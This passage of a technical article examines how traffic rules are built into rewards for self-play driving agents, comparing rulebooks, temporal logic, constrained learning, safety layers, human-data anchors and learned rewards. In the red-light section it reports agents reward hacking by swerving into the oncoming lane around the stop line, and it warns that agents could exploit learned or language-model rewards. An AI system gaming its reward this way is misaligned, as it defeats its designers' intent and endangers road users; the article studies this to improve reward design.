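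An agent that has learned its own convention may be dangerous among drivers who follow a different one. According to *SPACeR* (2025), policies trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. CARLA's cars follow hand-written rules, and two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop. In other drives, it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both braked in time, but then neither cleared the way.

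More training of the same kind may not solve this. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports on agents trained by self-play for 100 billion steps. With both simple and complex rewards, the agents' at-fault collision rates depended on whether the surrounding cars were copies of themselves or followed a hand-written model. The paper credits Gigaflow's random weights with closing this gap, because they expose the agent to many kinds of driver. The Tartu team also used random weights, but its agents still relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

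### Why yielding is hard to score

Sisask and colleagues say they haven't found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded at a line, which complicates the obvious response of adding a penalty for failing to yield. Suppose a side-road car needs three seconds to cross the main road, and a main-road car is 60 metres away at 15 m/s, or four seconds from the crossing point. The side-road car can cross with a second to spare, but if a nervous driver on the main road brakes anyway, a check based on braking will record a violation.

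A check on which car crossed first fails in a different way, because the side-road car can cross first without forcing its way in if the main-road driver slows down early to let it out. To judge either case, the simulator would have to estimate what the main-road driver would have done if the side-road car had stayed behind the line. This is especially difficult in self-play, where the main-road car may have learned to slow down because it expects the side-road car to go.

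### Pedestrians and turning lanes

In 64 scenes, a pedestrian waited beside a crossing, and the agent stopped in 39% of them. The researchers then repeated the scenes with the pedestrian already walking across:

| What the agent did | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crossing | 14% |
| Drove over the crossing behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Drove over the crossing in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

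Sisask and colleagues count the first two rows as yielding, which gives a rate of 85%. If only stopping counted, the rate would be 14%. The reward has no term for letting pedestrians cross, so the yielding probably comes from the collision penalty. The agent can easily avoid a moving pedestrian by passing behind them, which takes less time than stopping. A waiting pedestrian brings no penalty unless they step out, and in most such scenes the agent drove on.

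The agent did much better at turning from the correct lane. It changed lanes before turning in all but one of the 128 scenes where it started in the wrong lane for its next turn. For left turns, it waited until one to three seconds before the turn to change lanes, but for about 90% of right turns it moved over almost immediately.

The reward may partly encode this rule, however. During training, the simulator places waypoints along legal routes through the lane network, and the agent has to pass within 1 to 3 metres of a waypoint to collect its reward. Lanes are usually about 3 metres wide, so a car in the wrong lane would often miss a waypoint. The agent may therefore have learned which lane to use from the waypoints alone, not from the risk of a crash.

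### Driving round a red light

The Tartu reward has a term for red lights, but the Transformer ran them even more often than stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of these violations. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training simulator penalises a car only if it touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light changes. The researchers suspect this difference explains these violations.

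The other 16%, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The simulator draws each stop line only across the lanes that enter the junction. The agent moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the red stop line and entered the junction without a penalty.

The reward penalizes this detour only lightly. With the weights used in testing, the penalty is 1 point for crossing the red line and 0.25 points per second for driving against the lane's direction, assuming the simulator measures direction against the lane the car is in. A one-second detour therefore carries a quarter of the penalty for running the light, and is worthwhile whenever the agent would lose more than 0.25 points by waiting. The designers wanted to keep cars out of the junction during a red light, but their term only penalizes crossing the line. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the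 junction while the light is red.

### Why did Gigaflow do better?

Gigaflow's agents almost never ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe they modelled the lights and the penalty in much the same way. This casts some doubt on their explanation for the 84%, because the same difference in definitions should have affected Gigaflow. The yellow phase may explain why the results differ. It lasted about 1.5 to 2.25 seconds during Gigaflow's training, so it gave a fairly reliable warning, but it could last anywhere from 0.5 to 10 seconds in the Tartu simulator.

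The Tartu agents also had much less practice. The Transformer trained for about as much driving time as Gigaflow had accumulated after 6 billion of its trillion steps. Around that stage, Gigaflow's cars still usually failed to merge from the far lane when an obstruction left only one lane open. However, the Deep Sets network had eleven times as much experience as the Transformer and didn't score clearly better. Larger networks also made little difference in the team's early trials.

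The choice of maps gave Gigaflow another advantage, since it trained on versions of CARLA's own towns, while the Tartu agents had never seen them. Variety in maps can matter a great deal. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained by self-play alone on 10 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 43% among rule-based cars, compared with 3% for agents trained on 10,000. (The paper also tests whether adding human driving data helps.)

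The Tartu results show that an agent can learn to avoid crashes at junctions without learning who has priority. However, they may overstate how often a better-trained agent would break rules dangerously. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues didn't run the same priority and pedestrian tests, so it's unknown whether their agents would follow the legal order of priority.

Both projects took place entirely in simulation. When a real robotaxi breaks a rule, for example by passing a stopped school bus, the cause could be its sensors, its map, its hand-written software or its training, so the violation alone isn't evidence that a reward term was missing.

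### Signs the agent can't see

Designers sometimes remove a rule from the agent's inputs as well as from its reward. nuPlan's score ignores stop signs, so when the Tübingen group adapted *CaRL* to nuPlan, they dropped the stop-sign layer from the agent's input image to save rendering time. The agent can learn to be careful at certain kinds of junction, but it can't tell whether a junction has a stop sign. Adding a stop-sign penalty later would do little good unless the designers also restored the layer.

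The group kept the traffic lights in the image, although the nuPlan version of the reward has no red-light term. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that running a red light can improve a planner's nuPlan score, because the score doesn't penalise the violation but does reward progress and penalise hard braking. A light can still help the agent avoid collisions by helping it predict whether cross traffic will move. The yield lines in Tartu were probably less useful for prediction, because every moving vehicle in training used the same policy. If that policy ignores the lines, they don't help an agent predict which car will go first.

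## Can traffic rules be added without losing the benefits of a simple reward?

A designer can add a traffic rule to a reward function as one more weighted term. With such a term, Gigaflow's agents almost never ran red lights, but some of the Tartu agents avoided the penalty by driving around the end of the stop line. Each new term must also be balanced against all the others. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to add rules with fewer weights, or none.

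### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its cars. A rule is a function that measures how badly a drive violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. It could measure the number of seconds above the speed limit, or the kinetic energy that the car transfers to people in a collision. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. If every pair of rules is ranked, the planner compares two drives on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, so a lower rule can never outweigh a higher one.

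Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when a pedestrian steps out. A solid line separates the car from the oncoming lane, which is empty. The rulebook ranks hitting people first, crossing the line second and losing time third. The car can brake at 6 m/s² without delay, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. (The times in the table are invented.)

| Distance to pedestrian | Manoeuvre | Impact speed | Time over the line | Time lost |
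|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Brake in lane | 6.7 m/s | 0 s | 5 s |
| 15 m | Swerve across the line | 0 m/s | 2 s | 0 s |
| 25 m | Brake in lane | 0 m/s | 0 s | 5 s |
| 25 m | Swerve across the line | 0 m/s | 2 s | 0 s |

The planner swerves at 15 metres and brakes at 25 metres. The designer didn't have to write an exception to the solid-line rule, because it follows from the order. A weighted sum can get either case wrong. If it subtracts 1 point per m/s of impact and 4 points per second over the line, hitting the pedestrian loses 6.7 points and swerving loses 8. A heavier collision weight would correct this case, but with any finite weight, a slow enough impact would still lose fewer points than the swerve.

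The order of the rules can also decide which vehicle the car hits. Censi and colleagues gave their planner a false scene in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and approached at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it couldn't avoid a collision. (By a rough calculation, it would have hit the vehicle in its own lane at about 4 m/s.) With one rule for all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the longer path left more room to brake. When the researchers gave avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stayed in its lane. They argue that regulators should settle such priorities after public debate.

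A strict ranking of goals is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Every drive carries some risk of a collision, and a parked car usually carries the least. If reducing collision risk ranks above progress, the best plan is to stay parked. This is the opposite of the fault that Knox and colleagues found in early rewards. A designer can avoid this by treating any risk below some level as zero, but choosing that level again means trading safety against progress.

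Ranking the rules reduces the need for weights but doesn't eliminate it. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups. A single weighted sum of 200 rules involves 19,900 pairwise trade-offs. Dividing the rules into a dozen equal ranked groups, with a weighted sum inside each, leaves about 1,600 trade-offs.

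nuTonomy's planner compared candidate paths, and *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies rulebooks to another method that calculates the car's motion from a model. Standard reinforcement learning instead maximises one expected number, and no weighted sum fully reproduces a strict order when violations can be arbitrarily small.

### A rulebook inside a reward

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, avoided this problem by turning the ranks back into weights. They built 1,000 CARLA scenes in which an object blocks the agent's lane and the agent has to cross a solid line to pass it, as German law allows. The agent earns 60 points for passing the object and returning to its lane, or 10 for passing without returning. It is penalised for collisions, leaving the lane and leaving the road. Near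 the object, the weight on the lane and road penalties drops from 1 to 0.1.

Suppose the agent spends 20 metres in the oncoming lane and the reward's other scaling factors are all 1. It loses 20 points at the normal weight and 2 at the reduced one. Either way, it gains more by passing than by waiting, which earns nothing. The reduced weight makes the manoeuvre easier to learn but may not have been necessary. With the same scaling, 10 metres in the oncoming lane at the reduced weight would lose as many points as a collision, so the ranking still depends on tuning.

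An agent with direct control of speed and steering failed, and adding the rulebook made no clear difference. Most of the improvement came from letting the agent choose a whole path at a time. Adding the rulebook to that version improved it further, but it still sometimes failed, mostly because it returned to the lane too early. The simulator also supplied the reward function with a signal when an obstacle was near. On a real road, the system would have to determine on its own whether an exception applied.

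### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Bogdoll and colleagues wrote their three rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Theirs have the simplest form, such as G(in_lane), where G means "at every moment". Maierhofer and colleagues had formalised traffic rules for motorways in 2020. *SanDRA* (2025), a decision-making system for automated vehicles, uses the safe-distance rule from German traffic law, which in outline is

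G( precedes → Δs > d_safe ).

At every moment, if another vehicle is ahead, the gap Δs must exceed a safe distance that depends on both speeds. As it stands, the agent breaks this rule whenever another car cuts in close ahead. A designer could add a grace period, here an invented 3 seconds:

G( precedes and no cut-in during the last 3 s → Δs > d_safe ).

The formula is either true or false for a whole drive, which gives an agent little to learn from. Signal temporal logic, a related language, gives a graded score. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) cites work that uses it for lane keeping, speed limits and the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Signal temporal logic replaces the comparison Δs > d_safe, which checks whether the gap exceeds the safe distance, with the margin Δs − d_safe. The operator G ("always") then takes the smallest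 margin over the drive.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead of an agent at the same speed, and the agent brakes gently at 1 m/s². The safe distance assumes a reaction time of 1 second and equal braking at 6 m/s²:

| Time since cut-in | Agent's speed | Gap | Safe distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | −10 m |
| 1 s | 19 m/s | 10.5 m | 15.8 m | −5.3 m |
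| 2 s | 18 m/s | 12 m | 11.7 m | +0.3 m |
| 3 s | 17 m/s | 14.5 m | 7.8 m | +6.8 m |

The drive scores −10 without the grace period, even though the agent responded well. The grace period raises the score to +6.8 if the margin stays at least that large afterwards. An agent that ignores the cut-in still scores −10.

Turning this score into a reward raises further problems. Because only the worst moment counts, the agent gets no credit for improving any other moment. The agent also receives the score only at the end of the drive, unless the designer splits it into steps. The grace period depends on past events, so an agent without memory needs an extra input to know whether it applies. A designer who combines rules must also compare different units, such as metres of following distance and metres per second of speeding, which again requires some form of weighting.

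The formula also has the weaknesses of the metric it uses. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance and notes that time-to-collision (TTC) would also work. With a TTC threshold, an agent could satisfy the formula and still tailgate.

Only some traffic rules have been formalised. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reported that nobody had yet published a comprehensive formal set, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) found only one work dealing with junctions among those it reviewed. Researchers have since formalised more of the German rules, including some for intersections, but a rule such as giving way still needs a reliable test of whether the agent gave way, and the Tartu team couldn't find one.

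### Limiting the rate of violations

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer specifies how many violations are acceptable and lets training find the weight. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, set out the usual form. Training maximises the expected return J(π) of a policy π, subject to a limit η on its expected discounted cost D(π). The common method solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η).

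The multiplier λ acts as a penalty weight. It rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it.

Suppose each drive has one red light, running it gains the agent 0.2 points before a penalty of λ, and the designer allows violations in 1% of drives. After each round of training, λ changes by 0.1 × (violation rate − 0.01). At first λ is 0 and the agent runs every light, so λ climbs by 0.099 per round and reaches 0.297 after three rounds. The penalty now exceeds the gain, and if the agent adapts immediately, it stops running lights. λ then falls by 0.001 per round and drops below 0.2 after about 100 rounds. The agent runs every light for one round, λ jumps back up, and the cycle repeats.

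Averaged over many rounds, the violation rate is exactly the permitted 1%. But the designer keeps only one policy, which in this example runs either every red light or none. Real policies change more gradually, so their violation rates swing less, but designers still have to tune how fast λ changes and test the policy they keep.

The guarantee applies to an average over the simulated traffic, so a single drive can still contain several violations, and it holds only if training finds a policy that meets the limit. Discounting also makes later violations count less toward the limit. At ten steps a second with γ = 0.99, a violation 30 seconds into a drive counts only 5% as much as one at the start. With a limit of zero, λ can never fall. If every moving policy carries some risk, λ keeps growing until the agent learns to stay still.

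Li and Okhrin used this method to limit risk to other road users, not violations of traffic law. Their cost function combines the probability of a collision with the harm it would do, and they trained on recorded traffic that included cyclists and pedestrians. Dangerous moments are rare in these recordings, so training replays them more often. They report lower risk than the comparison methods, and the driving was no worse. The same mechanism would work for any rule whose violations a simulator can count. A designer can probably defend a limit of running one red light in 10,000 more easily than a weight of 0.7.

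### Blocking illegal actions

A safety layer can enforce traffic rules outside the reward, so the reward can stay short. The layer checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces any that fail. *SanDRA* does this for a language model that chooses manoeuvres. It checks the rules with reachability analysis, which calculates the states a vehicle could get into, because its designers considered putting the rules in the model's instructions too ambiguous.

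A minimal version of the rule layer might check whether the car could still stop in time after the proposed action. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 22 metres from a stationary car, and can brake at 6 m/s², and the agent chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for one step, 19.0 metres remain and it needs 19.8 to stop, so the layer rejects the action. If the car holds its speed, 19.0 metres remain and it needs 18.75, so the layer allows the action. At the next step, the layer makes the car brake.

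This guarantees that the car stops in time if the position, speed and braking figures are right and the obstacle doesn't move. If a wet road halves the braking to 3 m/s², the same layer lets the car hit the obstacle at 10.5 m/s. In traffic, the guarantee also depends on assumptions about what other drivers might do. A check that allows for everything they could physically do would block most merges, but if it assumes they obey the law, the guarantee no longer holds when they don't.

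*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) derives limits of this kind from the traffic rules. It writes the rules in temporal logic and calculates how much free space each vehicle may use so that the vehicles can comply. This method suits rules about where a car may be and when, but the agent still has to learn good judgement within the permitted space.

Designers must also decide whether to add the layer during or after training. If they add it only after training, the agent may keep proposing illegal actions, and the layer may have to intervene often and abruptly. If they use it during training, the agent never experiences the results of its bad choices and may come to depend on the layer, unless the reward penalises each intervention, which would add another term to weigh against the others.

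### Thirty minutes of human driving

Human drivers follow many rules that are hard to define. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, adds knowledge of these rules without adding reward terms. The reward is very coarse, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate 200 clips of human driving, each 9 seconds long, for a total of 30 minutes. They then froze this "anchor" and trained a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. During self-play, a penalty on the difference between the two networks pulls the policy towards the anchor:

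loss = PPO loss + 0.075 × D_KL(anchor ‖ policy).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the policy rarely does what the anchor would often do. If the anchor waits at a junction 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.76 when the policy waits 10% of the time and 0.37 when it waits half the time. In principle, even a weak pull towards human habits could teach the policy who goes first, which self-play alone does not determine.

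The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, among road users who replayed their recorded movements:

| | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reaching the goal without either | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Average time to finish | 3.8 s | 6.4 s |

At-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the agent left the road more often, so the share of clean drives hardly changed. The remaining collisions were much milder. At-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from about 50 to about one. Slower driving probably explains some of this, since the agent trained by self-play alone tended to rush. More human data made little difference, and the at-fault rate with 3 hours of data was 0.6%.

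The paper doesn't measure compliance with traffic law. From videos, the researchers judged that the anchored agents kept longer gaps, cut in less often and yielded at intersections, but they give no counts. The agents can't see traffic lights, so they can learn to stop at red only indirectly, for instance from how other cars move. Any habit in the recordings, good or bad, also carries over to the agents. Expert drivers supplied the data here, but an anchor trained on nuPlan's recordings might learn to run red lights.

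### Learning the reward from judgements

Instead of imitating people, an agent can learn from their opinions. In the usual method, people watch pairs of drives and choose the better one. A network then learns a score s for each drive so that the probability of preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If people prefer A to B nine times out of ten, A's score should be 2.2 points higher than B's. Reinforcement learning then uses the score as its reward. This method can cover rules that nobody knows how to write down, such as not intimidating a cyclist.

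The learned score is reliable only for drives like those people compared, but training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, including drives that nobody judged. For example, if the clips don't show the colour of the traffic lights, viewers may prefer smooth drives to ones that stop for no visible reason, and the agent would then score higher by running red lights. The agent could also exploit simpler loopholes, such as the stretches of path left unchecked by the human-rated score that *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* modified.

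A language model could do the judging more cheaply, but an agent could learn to exploit its mistakes. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) tested a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, on an easier task, sorting passengers' requests into "fast", "comfort" and "stop". It got 32 of 33 right but mistook one request to stop for a request for comfort. An occasional error like this does limited harm in their system, which asks the passenger to confirm. If the model supplied the reward, however, a consistent error could teach the agent a bad habit.

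### An imaginary stopped car

Braoui and colleagues trained their driving agents with a hand-written reward, not with the language model. The agents control only their speed, on a simulated road with one lane each way, two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing. The reward already had a TTC penalty with τ = 2 seconds, a bonus for a human-like headway, and penalties for speeding and collisions.

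At first, the researchers also penalised the agent if it came within a set distance of a red light or an occupied crossing without braking. Long distances made it stop too early, while shorter ones let it avoid the penalty altogether and learn to break the rule. They don't explain how, but it may be because the agent decides only once a second. At 14 m/s, it can be 12 metres before the line at one decision and 2 metres past it at the next, so it might pass through a 10-metre zone without being detected there.

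The researchers then borrowed an idea from traffic modelling. Whenever the light is yellow or red, or a pedestrian is crossing, the simulator places an imaginary car of zero length at the stop line. To the agent, this is a stationary vehicle ahead, so the rule becomes an ordinary case of following another car, and the terms for TTC and headway already cover it. Because TTC to a stationary car is distance divided by speed, the penalty starts further away when the agent is faster. The agent can slow by at most 3 m/s each second:

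| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance at which the TTC penalty starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.2 m | 10 m |
| 10 m/s | 16.7 m | 20 m |
| 14 m/s | 32.7 m | 28 m |

A fixed distance of 30 metres would be far too long at 5 m/s and slightly too short at 14 m/s. The time-to-collision threshold fits much better, although above 12 m/s the agent has to learn to brake before the penalty starts.

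The reward still has a separate rule term, which gives −10 for running a light or stopping without reason and +2 for stopping correctly. This avoids the Roach agents' problem of waiting at green lights, because driving at the speed limit in "fast" mode earns 3 points per step, more than the 2 for standing at a red light.

Each agent completed 25 test drives without a collision, which is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 11%. The published results don't count red-light violations, so the claim that the imaginary car works better than the distance thresholds rests on the researchers' account of their own tuning.

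The method suits rules that require a car to stop at a certain place while some condition holds. For a stop sign, the imaginary car also has to disappear once the agent has stopped. Giving way is harder, because the simulator must check whether the gap in traffic is large enough before it places the car, and that check is already the give-way rule. An imaginary car at a stop line can't represent rules about speed limits, solid lines or driving on the correct side of the road.

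Even where the method applies, the imaginary car can appear too late. If the light turns yellow when the agent is 5 metres from the line and travelling at 14 m/s, TTC is immediately 0.36 seconds, and the agent gets a large penalty it could have avoided only by approaching the green light slowly. An agent that can steer might also drive around the imaginary car, as the Tartu agents drove around the stop line, unless the designer blocks every lane.

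### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Rules it can cover | What the designer still has to set | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook in a planner | any rule with a measure of violation | the order, and weights within a rank | about 15 rules in nuTonomy's cars; published tests in a few scenes |
| Rulebook in a reward | the same | a weight for each rank, and when exceptions apply | 1,000 CARLA scenes, three rules |
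| Temporal logic | rules with testable conditions | definitions, time limits and a common scale | many formalised rules, few used in training |
| Constrained learning | violations a simulator can count | a limit for each rule, and how fast λ moves | recorded traffic, for risk instead of law |
| Safety layer | rules it can check in advance | a model of the car and other drivers | depends on that model |
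| Human anchor | habits visible in the data | the strength of the pull | 20 billion steps and 10,000 test scenes, with no measure of legal compliance |
| Learned judgements | anything the judges notice | which drives to compare, and how | no test of traffic rules among the projects above |
| Imaginary stopped car | stopping at a place | when the car appears | 25 drives per agent |

The largest experiments still use weighted terms. Gigaflow drew most of its weights at random, so its designers had to choose ranges for them instead of exact values. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* used a version of this method to train the teacher agent for a camera-based planner. That planner averaged 38.5 in the HUGSIM simulator, compared with 35.7 for a planner of the same design trained on human driving. Designers still have to add any missing rule, for example as a red-light penalty, but with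 random weights they don't need to find the perfect weight before training. They can then choose a careful setting for the finished agent and test how often it breaks the rule.
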